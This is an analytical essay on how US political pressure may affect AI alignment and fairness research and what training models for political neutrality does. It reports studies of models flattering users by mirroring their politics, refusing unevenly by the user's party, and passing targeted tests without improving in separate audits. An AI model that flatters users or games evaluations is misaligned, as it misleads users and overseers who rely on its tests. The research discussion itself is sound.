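Research that nobody proposes is much harder to count than cancelled grants, and the best attempt to count it comes from economics. In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied what happened after federal agencies began flagging words such as "diversity" and "climate change" in research documents in early 2025. They collected 14,412 working papers released since 2020. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so a sudden change in the text reflects the authors' own decisions. They used an AI model to sort the flagged words in each abstract by context, because in economics "equity" often means shares and "race" can mean a contest between firms.

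The researchers then compared universities where the NSF provides an above-median share of research spending with universities that rely on it less. At the NSF-reliant universities, the probability that an abstract used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others. Papers that acknowledged NSF money did not account for the drop. Rohner and colleagues conclude that economists censored themselves because they worried about their careers and future grants.

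This is better evidence than a survey because it measures what people did. The change came quickly, and most papers released in 2025 must have been under way before the agencies flagged any words, so researchers probably toned down, postponed or shelved existing work more often than they chose new subjects. Fear may not explain the whole effect, because universities that lost grants on gender or climate may also have lost assistants and data that other projects on those subjects needed.

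In Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, a survey of 4,003 American academics in autumn 2025, 20% said they had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies, and 8% had lost a federal grant that year. Among computer scientists, 38% said federal policy had reduced the funding available to them, which was close to the average for all respondents. They were not significantly more likely than social scientists to have avoided topics. However, only about 3% of those invited responded, and academics who were upset about politics may be overrepresented.

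Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump's second first 100 days* reported a similar pattern among political scientists that spring. Seventy-six percent saw no change in academic freedom in research at their universities since January, and 22% saw a decline. A fifth of the 760 respondents said there were topics they were not studying at the time, according to Times Higher Education.

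AI companies employ many of the leading alignment researchers, and none of this evidence covers them. The NSF doesn't pay their salaries, but their employers may depend on federal contracts.

Testimony from academics who study AI is also limited. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, examine how chatbots reason about race, gender and culture. They argue that Trump's order on "woke AI" turns federal contracting into a tool for disciplining developers with progressive goals. They report noticing changes in GPT-5's political forthrightness and in Claude 4's expressions of compassion, but call this anecdotal. They conducted their systematic interviews with chatbots in November 2024, before the order, so the interviews can't show its effect.

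The paper also suggests one way researchers might adapt. Under a heading that includes "woke nonsense", Dunivin and colleagues address engineers who care only about intelligence and argue that a model must understand culture to work well in different countries. This may be ordinary persuasion, but if many researchers are presenting fairness work as a contribution to performance, counts of politically sensitive words will exaggerate how much research has disappeared.

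### Demands for records and the Stanford comparison

On 13 March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. His requests covered the period since January 2020 and included attempts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Engadget's headline calls the requests subpoenas, but the House Judiciary Committee lists them as letters, which a company can refuse without defying a legal order.

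Jordan did use subpoenas in a separate investigation of foreign censorship. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that technology companies had given him thousands of documents by March 2026, when he reminded ten of them, including OpenAI and xAI, that they also had to hand over their communications with European officials. A researcher who knows that a hostile committee might read her memo on harmful bias has a reason to write less down. No company has publicly said that it stopped a study because of Jordan's demands, but one that had stopped a study would be unlikely to announce it.

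Jordan's committee had earlier investigated the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied election rumours and child abuse online. The committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and conservative activists sued the researchers, accusing them of helping the government censor Americans. Stanford reportedly spent millions of dollars on legal costs. By June 2024, the observatory's founding director and research manager had left or were leaving, and much of its work, including its election research, had ended. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the group because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and the work on child safety would continue.

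The Stanford case shows that critics can damage a research programme without winning a lawsuit or banning anything. It also fits the idea that pressure redirects research, because the subject that survived, child safety, has support in both parties. A university group that relies on one or two federal grants to study AI fairness could be just as vulnerable.

The comparison doesn't fit a large AI company well. The observatory depended on grants, while Anthropic has paying customers and could afford to sue the government in two courts. Stanford could stop studying elections, but a company that sells a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should talk about abortion. The company also needs research on honesty and obedience to sell products that work. Critics accused the observatory of flagging other people's posts for removal, whereas an alignment team shapes its own company's product.

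### What companies have kept publishing

OpenAI's model specification grew after Trump took office, whereas one would expect shorter or vaguer specifications if political pressure had silenced AI companies. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and a much longer one in February 2025, three weeks after the inauguration. The new version gave more guidance on contested subjects, telling the model not to avoid sensitive topics and not to steer users towards an agenda. OpenAI also gave up its copyright so that anyone could reuse the text. Some observers suspected the company of courting the new administration, but it said that it had long believed in giving users more control. If the observers were right, the pressure changed what OpenAI wrote without reducing how much it published. OpenAI was still revising the document in August 2026.

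Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is longer and more philosophical. Anthropic again asks Claude to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, and also asks it to make the best case for most positions when a user wants one. Few politicians of either party would object to that. Anthropic takes a bolder position on power, telling Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks.

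Anthropic published the constitution a month before the government banned its products, so the constitution is limited evidence of the company's willingness to publish after the ban. Anthropic's research from after the ban is a better test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May, while Anthropic was fighting the government in court. The paper describes experiments on training values into older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

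This is value-alignment research in the strict sense, and Anthropic published it despite having the most obvious reason of any company not to. But the experiments deal with misconduct that nobody in either party defends. A paper on whether the constitution changes what Claude tells people about abortion or immigration would have been a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to publish under political pressure, because partisans could have publicized either result.

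Microsoft, a major federal contractor, published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and it ranks human control above capability and autonomy. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft's leading rules are about human control, an issue that does not divide Democrats from Republicans.

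These documents are strong evidence that the pressure has not broadly reduced alignment research and its publication, but weaker evidence that it has had no narrower effect. The companies mostly promise to be neutral on contested political issues. They had commercial reasons to do so before the backlash, because a chatbot that takes sides on abortion annoys many potential customers.

Companies have also deleted politically awkward wording. In January 2025, OpenAI removed a line from an economic policy paper that said models should aim to be "politically unbiased by default". OpenAI said it was streamlining the paper and that the Model Spec made the same point. That March, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had taken down a web page about promises it had made to the Biden administration, including research on bias and discrimination. Anthropic said it still stood by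 the promises. A company can make such edits without changing its research, so they mainly show that companies pay attention to who is in power.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

Competition made AI companies secretive well before the current backlash. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. A company that doesn't explain how it trains its reward models may therefore be keeping its methods from rivals, whether or not it is also worried about Congress.

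Lawsuits have a similar effect, because a plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal studies. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had told Congress that Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including politics, race and children, after a whistleblower leaked internal documents in 2021. The employees said that Meta had advised researchers to involve lawyers or to describe their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, a leak and the fear of lawsuits discouraged some of the same research that the backlash against "woke AI" might discourage.

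Scientists also face pressure from within academia. Rohner and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 4% of American faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their research, talks or other publications. They also cite work arguing that scientists often censor colleagues to protect social groups from harm. A researcher who found that a popular safety method made models more left-wing might therefore worry about how her colleagues would react, as well as Republicans.

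These causes are hard to separate because in each case no paper appears. Counting publications doesn't help, since a laboratory that publishes 60 alignment studies one year and 80 the next could still have shelved 20 others for political reasons. A lack of papers on a subject doesn't prove that political pressure suppressed them either, because the laboratory may never have planned to study it.

### Fairness, value alignment and catastrophic risk

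Whether pressure reduces research depends a good deal on the field. Fairness researchers, who study whether AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others, are the most exposed, because many work at universities on federal grants and can hardly describe their subject without the word "bias". NIST removed their field by name from its research agreement. The pressure has probably reduced this research in the United States, though nobody has measured by how much.

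Value-alignment research depends more on companies, since few universities can afford to train a leading model or have access to one. Companies have kept publishing specifications and experiments, so the field shows little sign of having shrunk. Some of the work has probably moved towards political neutrality, which federal buyers now ask about. Companies are most likely to skip studies of how training affects a model's views on race, gender or abortion, since they can do so without harming their products.

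Complaints about "woke AI" are least likely to affect researchers who work on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Few of their subjects appear on a list of diversity terms, and the federal consortium kept its group on chemical and biological security. These researchers face a different political objection, that safety work slows the country down. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. NIST may have deleted "AI safety" as much because of that view as because of any dispute over progressive values.

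Pressure on fairness research can still hurt alignment research. A student who loses a place on a fairness project may never go on to study deception in AI models. The fields also share methods. Researchers in both may change one detail of a request and check for a difference in the model's behavior that shouldn't be there. That detail might be the user's race or a sign that the model is being monitored.

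### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the economists' study with AI papers, comparing authors who rely heavily on federal money with authors who don't, before and after the agencies flagged words in early 2025. For company researchers, they could compare firms with large federal contracts with firms with few, before and after the ban on Anthropic. Because the number of AI papers is growing fast, they should measure each subject's share of the total. They would also need people to read a sample of papers to tell whether researchers had dropped a subject or only changed the words they use for it.

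If the share of papers on contested values fell mainly among authors exposed to the pressure, that would support the claim that research has shrunk. If the same authors published more on political neutrality or security, that would suggest their research had been redirected. If exposed and unexposed authors changed in the same way, competition or fashion would be a better explanation than politics.

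An anonymous survey of company researchers could uncover work that was never published, but people may not trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment avoids this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I dropped a project because it was too expensive", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I dropped a project because of political risk". If, hypothetically, the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.6, about 10% have dropped a project for political reasons, and nobody has had to admit it. The method needs large samples, which would be hard to get in a field this small.

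Companies hold the most direct evidence. Each company could give an independent auditor a confidential list of the alignment projects it started, finished, published and abandoned, with the reason for each decision recorded at the time. The auditor could publish totals for the whole industry without naming a project or a company. A company could sincerely deny that the pressure had reduced its research because its researchers had learned not to propose the affected projects, so the auditor should also ask how many proposals on contested subjects reached managers each year.

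Another test will come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and Jordan loses his chairmanship. If companies have shelved research because they feared his committee, they should then start to publish some of it, unless they expect Democrats to make demands of their own.

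## What training for neutrality does to a model

Political pressure could also harm alignment research without shrinking it, if companies redirect the work toward meeting a political demand, usually for neutrality. A developer has to define neutrality in a way a model can learn, and the result depends heavily on the definition the developer picks.

### Four ways to be neutral about abortion

When a user asks whether abortion should be legal, a model could decline to answer, set out the best case for each side, or state only facts that both sides accept, such as the law in the user's state. It could also give whichever answer wins similar approval from supporters and opponents of legal abortion.

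A model that declines to answer treats both camps alike but doesn't help the user. Presenting both sides is more useful, but someone has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include. If the model states only agreed facts, people can still dispute which facts it chose. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much of the budget should go to schools. If the model replies that schools currently get 30%, the user may take that as support for 30%. Aiming for equal approval from both camps leaves these judgments to the public, but the public may approve of something false.

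Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer can be fully neutral. Even a commitment to tolerance and civility puts some values ahead of others. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. AI adds technical obstacles, because the training text and the raters carry biases. Outputs are also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

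"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" argues that developers should still aim for neutrality, because it comes in degrees, and lists eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own answer as biased. A company can make its system treat every user alike, make it reflect each user's own politics, or publish its biases. A market can offer many systems with different leanings. A system can't both treat every user alike and reflect each user's politics, so an official who demands neutrality without specifying which kind leaves that choice to whoever writes the test.

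What counts as neutral can depend on the type of question. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts and wrote separate standards for factual questions, requests to argue one side, loaded questions, questions about what ought to happen, and open-ended questions. An answer that meets the relevant standard is rated only as "approximate neutrality".

### Approval from both sides

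Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose the fourth meaning in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and test it on a large sample of Americans. They start with how much each side of an issue approves of each possible answer. They discard an answer if some other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that survive form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides:

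$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the frontier, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores. Stray and colleagues call this point maximum equal approval. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

The choice of rule can change which answer a model learns to give. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans approve of answer A, while 66% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans approve of answer B. Both answers are on the frontier, because Democrats prefer A and Republicans prefer B. If the parties are the same size, A averages 70% approval and B averages 65%, so training for average approval teaches the model to give A. Maximizing approval in the less satisfied party favors B, with 64% against 50%, and so does the smallest-gap rule.

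The average also depends on the raters' party mix. A has the higher average whenever Democrats make up more than about 37% of raters, so a company could change what its model learns just by recruiting raters in different places. The other two rules give the same result for any mix with enough raters from each party to measure that party's approval.

Those two rules can select different answers, though. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans approve of a third answer, C. The smallest-gap rule still selects B, even though C's approval is 16 points higher among Republicans and only one point lower among Democrats. The rule based on the less satisfied party's approval selects C, which seems more sensible. In Stray and colleagues' data, the choice between these rules made little difference.

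The study covered 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control. Its 200 prompts came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral questions to heated ones. Five models answered each prompt in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Then 7,434 Americans each gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of issues on which each kind of answer was the most neutral by the study's definition.

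| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
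| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Raters on each side scored the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than an answer that took their own side. Grok's default answers also won almost equal approval from the two sides, but both liked the balanced answers better. A company that aimed only to close the approval gap between the parties could therefore end up with a model that neither party likes very much.

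Including the other side in an answer lowered approval on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion, and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Heated prompts also led to lower approval than neutral ones.

These results support the hope that one chatbot could serve both parties, but they are limited to single answers, and only GPT wrote balanced ones. Stray and colleagues deliberately left out disputes that are mainly about facts, where relying on approval is much more dangerous.

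### When a true answer favours one party

Suppose someone asks whether the 2020 presidential election was stolen. The true answer is no, which many Republicans would dislike. Hypothetically, 95% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans might approve of a plain "no", while 60% of each party might approve of an answer that reviewed the claims without reaching a conclusion. The balanced-approval rule would then select the evasive answer. The rule can also conflict with truths that some people on the left dislike. For example, left-wing opponents of nuclear power may not want to hear that it causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of energy.

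President Trump's order on "woke AI" requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its wording allows a model to meet both requirements, because telling the truth is not manipulating an answer in favour of a dogma. But vendors have to pass tests as well as follow principles. If a test rewards a model for treating two claims alike when only one is true, training for that test makes the model less truthful.

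Stray and colleagues expect their method to favour accuracy, because people on each side will object when the other side's argument is misleading. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The method may work for a dispute about the effects of a tax, but on the 2020 election, many of the objections would be to true statements.

A safer approach is to settle the factual part of a question first and apply neutrality only to the remaining disagreement about values. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* similarly counts it as a failure when a model gives weak and strong evidence equal standing. Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, but they have to defend that decision with evidence instead of a poll.

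Current models mostly avoid false balance in the clearest cases. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, the user revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whatever view the user had revealed. Grok gave way the most to climate sceptics. Timoneda registered the study in July 2026, almost a year after Trump's order, so the order had not made most systems evasive on these topics. But these are easy cases, and pressure would probably affect answers about less settled facts first.

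Older models did worse. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested chatbots on conspiracy theories and found that two versions gave both sides in a way that lent the theories some credence. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought models should simply affirm. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. Ceron and colleagues warn that giving every opinion an equal chance could even violate constitutions or human rights.

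### Evasive answers and uneven refusals

Training for balance can make a model evasive because saying little is an easy way to sound fair. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, designed a training method to prevent this. Their paper, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, begins with an example from GPT-5.5. When they asked the model in the same words to criticise Christianity and Islam, it listed ten ways Christianity had done harm, but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

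Researchers found that a model rewarded only for an even tone learns to hedge, refuse and recite both sides, while a model rewarded only for helpfulness learns to adopt any slant in the user's request. They therefore combined the two rewards. To score tone, an AI judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest score to answers midway between them. The training program multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it sounded.

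Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the scores of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 21% to 62% for even tone and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness. Its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired requests, which the researchers had not used in training. However, an AI model wrote the examples that define what counts as neutral, and if those examples favor one side, the trained model will learn to favor it too.

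Phan and colleagues also tested Claude models with Anthropic's published system-prompt instructions on even-handedness. Claude's tone became more even, but its answers became less helpful at about the same rate. A company that edits the prompt in response to a complaint about bias may thus make its model less biased but also less helpful.

Refusals can also be partisan if a model refuses some people more than others. Timoneda found that on abortion, Google's open model Gemma never took a position, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 took one 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Claude therefore treated users differently according to their politics, despite Anthropic's stated aim of even-handedness. Timoneda counts any answer in which the model gives no view of its own as a refusal, even a thorough account of both sides, so Gemma's answers may still have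 been helpful.

### Mirroring the user's politics

A model can also reduce complaints by telling each user what they want to hear. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality and count it among their approximations of neutrality, though they warn that it may reinforce users' biases. A company whose chatbot agrees with everyone could say that it favours no party, but its users would get different answers to the same question and have no way of knowing.

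For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much models change their answers to match the user's politics. They gave six leading models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less, partly because they were already close to the Democratic ones.

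The models may also have guessed the politics of a user who revealed nothing. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Most identified the person asking as a researcher or pollster. Some of the left lean in questionnaires may therefore be sycophancy towards a presumed academic, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

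A model can mirror a user who states an opinion or one who only gives a label such as "conservative", and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the two cases. With only a label, the model has to infer the user's opinions from a stereotype. Memory features can supply the information without the user repeating it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's political views through its memory and custom instructions, then asked about unrelated subjects, and the answers changed to suit those views.

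None of these studies shows that political pressure causes mirroring, and models already flattered users before Trump's order. The danger is that neutrality tests will miss mirroring. The companies' own tests tell the model nothing about the user, so a model that flatters everyone can score well on them. On abortion, GPT-5.5 adapted to users on both sides, which looks symmetrical. Grok 3 also adapted to both sides, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives, yet their average positions were about the same. An agency could detect mirroring by repeating its test questions with users of different politics.

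### Whether political tuning spreads to other behaviour

Retraining a model to change its answers on taxes may also change it in ways nobody intended. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 (training it further) on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers. The answers were dry, factually defensible and free of any mention of parties or politicians. The model moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holidays and food. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left.

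Training on data that companies might use had similar effects. Fifty questions and answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity consultant, moved the model left almost as far as the left-leaning economics data did. Some answers from fine-tuned models were extreme. One model trained on right-leaning economics gave an answer endorsing a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ, and one trained on left-leaning economics gave an answer defending political violence when asked to make the case for revolution.

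The finding most relevant to safety came from nonpartisan training data. Graham and colleagues trained another model on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, and its resistance to users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change of tone can do that, a company that trains its model to sound more respectful of disputed beliefs might also make it worse at contradicting a user who has stopped taking medicine.

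Training GPT-4.1 on economics answers meant to be balanced also shifted it rightward. The researchers conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning associations for the model. GPT-4.1 probably leaned left at first, so some of this shift may have been towards the centre. Either way, developers can't assume that training on neutral text leaves everything else unchanged.

These experiments exaggerate the risk for a large developer, which would mix political examples with a lot of other training. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one kept a significant shift in only two of ten categories. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3, an open model. The researchers didn't test reasoning models or reinforcement learning, both of which are important in current training.

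Political training can also have good side effects. Before Phan and colleagues' training, Qwen3-14B's choices implied that it valued the lives of white people above those of other groups. Afterwards, it valued the groups' lives much more equally, although the training had rewarded only balanced and helpful answers to political prompts. Whether the side effects are good seems to depend on what the training rewards. Training a model to apply the same standard to both sides teaches a habit that is useful elsewhere, but training it to hold one side's opinions may teach it to imitate the kind of person who holds them.

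Training for neutrality may change a model's answers while changing little else. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that one post-trained model gave neutral answers to all 84 test prompts while its underlying partisan structure remained intact. Such neutrality would be easy to add, but a customer could also easily remove it by training the model further. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on Claude, training on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that a vendor could train a model to pass an agency's political test without making it more even-handed in ordinary use.

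These results are a reason for agencies to request a special system prompt rather than a retrained model. Graham and colleagues found that showing a model five of the training examples in a prompt shifted its answers on economics almost as much as fine-tuning did, but changed its answers on other subjects much less. A prompt can make answers less helpful, as one did with Claude, but the agency can remove it without affecting anyone else.

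### Tools that also serve censors

Ball and Hackemann raise a deeper worry about aiming alignment at political goals. Alignment methods can be used for any purpose, so every improvement also gives more control to whoever runs the training. The researcher who invents a technique has no say in how a government uses it.

They limit the charge of misuse to violations of internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, and to control that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. By this standard, a secret rule to protect a company's owner from criticism would be misuse, but an unpopular rule against insults would not.

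Their main evidence comes from China. Since August 2023, its rules for generative AI have required content to reflect "socialist core values" and have banned content that endangers national unity or harms the country's image. Chinese companies apply these rules throughout training. They filter the training text with lists of forbidden keywords and prepare the thousands of test and refusal questions that the regulator reportedly requires. The Communist Party's newspaper has been building a collection of approved text for these companies. Chatbots from DeepSeek and Baidu refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 2024, the regulator also announced plans for a chatbot guided by President Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

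This is good evidence that censors use alignment methods, but weaker evidence that alignment research made the censorship possible. Keyword filters are much older than chatbots, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban foreign models, as China has. Better alignment methods mainly let a censor block forbidden subjects more precisely while keeping the chatbot useful for everything else. That helps the censor, because a chatbot that refused half of all questions would have few users.

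Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because a model without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists. They call for independent audits of the values that companies train into models, tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can leave one they distrust. They also discuss a libertarian argument that jailbreaks are insurance for freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship, but the same jailbreak could release instructions for building a bomb.

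### How far the comparison with America holds

Ball and Hackemann include the Trump administration's pressure on technology companies among their examples of political influence over AI. The American purchasing rules require accuracy and balance, and only in what the government buys, whereas China tells companies which subjects a model must refuse and which values it must promote. Companies can also challenge American officials in court, as Anthropic did with partial success.

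*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, in which a model refuses a question because it is politically sensitive, from soft censorship, in which it answers but omits information or frames it selectively. Soft censorship is the likelier danger in the United States, where the rules mostly discourage refusals. A GSA draft, for example, prohibited models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies. A count of refusals would not detect a model that answers every question but gives a slightly kinder account of the president.

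The comparison is strongest in how pressure spreads. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may apply the strictest government's rules to all their users because training a separate model for each country costs too much. The American purchasing rules could spread the same way if agencies would not accept a separate prompt.

Private owners may resemble censors more than American officials do. Musk needed no law to have Grok's prompts edited when he disliked its answers, and Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment may protect a company that manipulates its own model. Agencies could expose such edits by using their power under the government's purchasing rules to ask for system prompts and bias tests. They could also use that power to demand edits of their own, and outsiders could tell requests for information from demands for edits only if the agencies published what they had asked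 for.

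## Ways to choose values that opposing parties can accept

People can accept a model's values because they like how it behaves or because they think the process for choosing its behaviour was fair. A Republican might find Gemini's answers on gun control balanced and still object that Google's staff decided what balance means. Vice President Vance's question about AI models, "who do they answer to?", was about how companies choose values, so a more balanced chatbot would not settle it.

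In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), participants helped divide an AI safety budget, either by joining a discussion themselves or by sending an AI agent to speak for them. They were more satisfied when they took part themselves, but rated the two procedures about equally fair.

### A shared minimum

One modest proposal is to train a few values firmly and leave everything else open. A developer would make its model honest, law-abiding and willing to accept human correction, and would train it not to take sides on questions such as abortion.

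The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's beliefs on others.

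Gabriel borrows the term "overlapping consensus" from the political philosopher John Rawls. It means that people agree on principles for a limited subject, though their reasons may differ. A Baptist may want a chatbot to be honest because lying is a sin, and an accountant may want the same because she needs correct figures. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. If Republicans tolerate a rule on AI only because Democrats control Congress, the rule may not outlast the next election.

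Rawls also imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks that such people would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want humans to be able to control it. That supports much of the proposed minimum, but people dispute each part once someone has to apply it.

Honesty has the broadest support. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Of these people, 49% asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. But they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A person who trusts government health advice and a person who thinks officials suppress evidence could both ask for a truthful chatbot and both be angry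 at the same answer.

A narrower rule would forbid a model from saying things it has reason to think are false. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, similarly separates people's wish for an AI that doesn't lie from their wish for one that gets facts right. Both parties could probably accept a ban on lying, but developers would still have to decide which sources to trust.

Lawfulness is harder to apply. Texas bans nearly all abortions and California protects access to them, so a law-abiding model has to decide which state's law applies when a Texan asks about ordering abortion pills from California. Lawfulness would also have favoured the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, since a company that promises only to obey the law has no ground for refusing "all lawful uses".

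If a model accepts correction, the question is who may correct it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, objects that Anthropic puts itself above customers and users in the order of authority it teaches Claude. A model that accepts correction would also accept retraining for a partisan purpose. But both parties should worry more about the alternative, a model that decides for itself which corrections are legitimate. Laws, contracts and public scrutiny can restrain the people who retrain a model, but they can do little about a model that resists retraining.

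Gabriel himself warned that agreement on words can hide disagreement about what they mean. People who agree that AI should be fair may still disagree about whether that means unbiased procedures or a fair division of the benefits. He cited a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found convergence on five values, including fairness and transparency. Companies had written the largest share of the documents. He concluded that talk of a consensus might be premature.

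Anthis and colleagues had the same problem in a preliminary experiment in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, wrote policies for governing groups of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that the discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget to produce real disagreement. Almost everyone will say yes if asked whether AI should be honest and lawful, so a useful test of the shared minimum would likewise show Republicans and Democrats a specific answer to the Texan's question.

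### Pluralistic alignment

A shared minimum doesn't settle how a model should handle questions outside it. Pluralistic alignment means designing models to serve people with differing values instead of following one fixed set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, so it would set out several positions on abortion. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model argues faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests, such as Catholic teaching or feminism. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as people do. If 60% of Americans held a view, the model would express it in about 60% of its answers.

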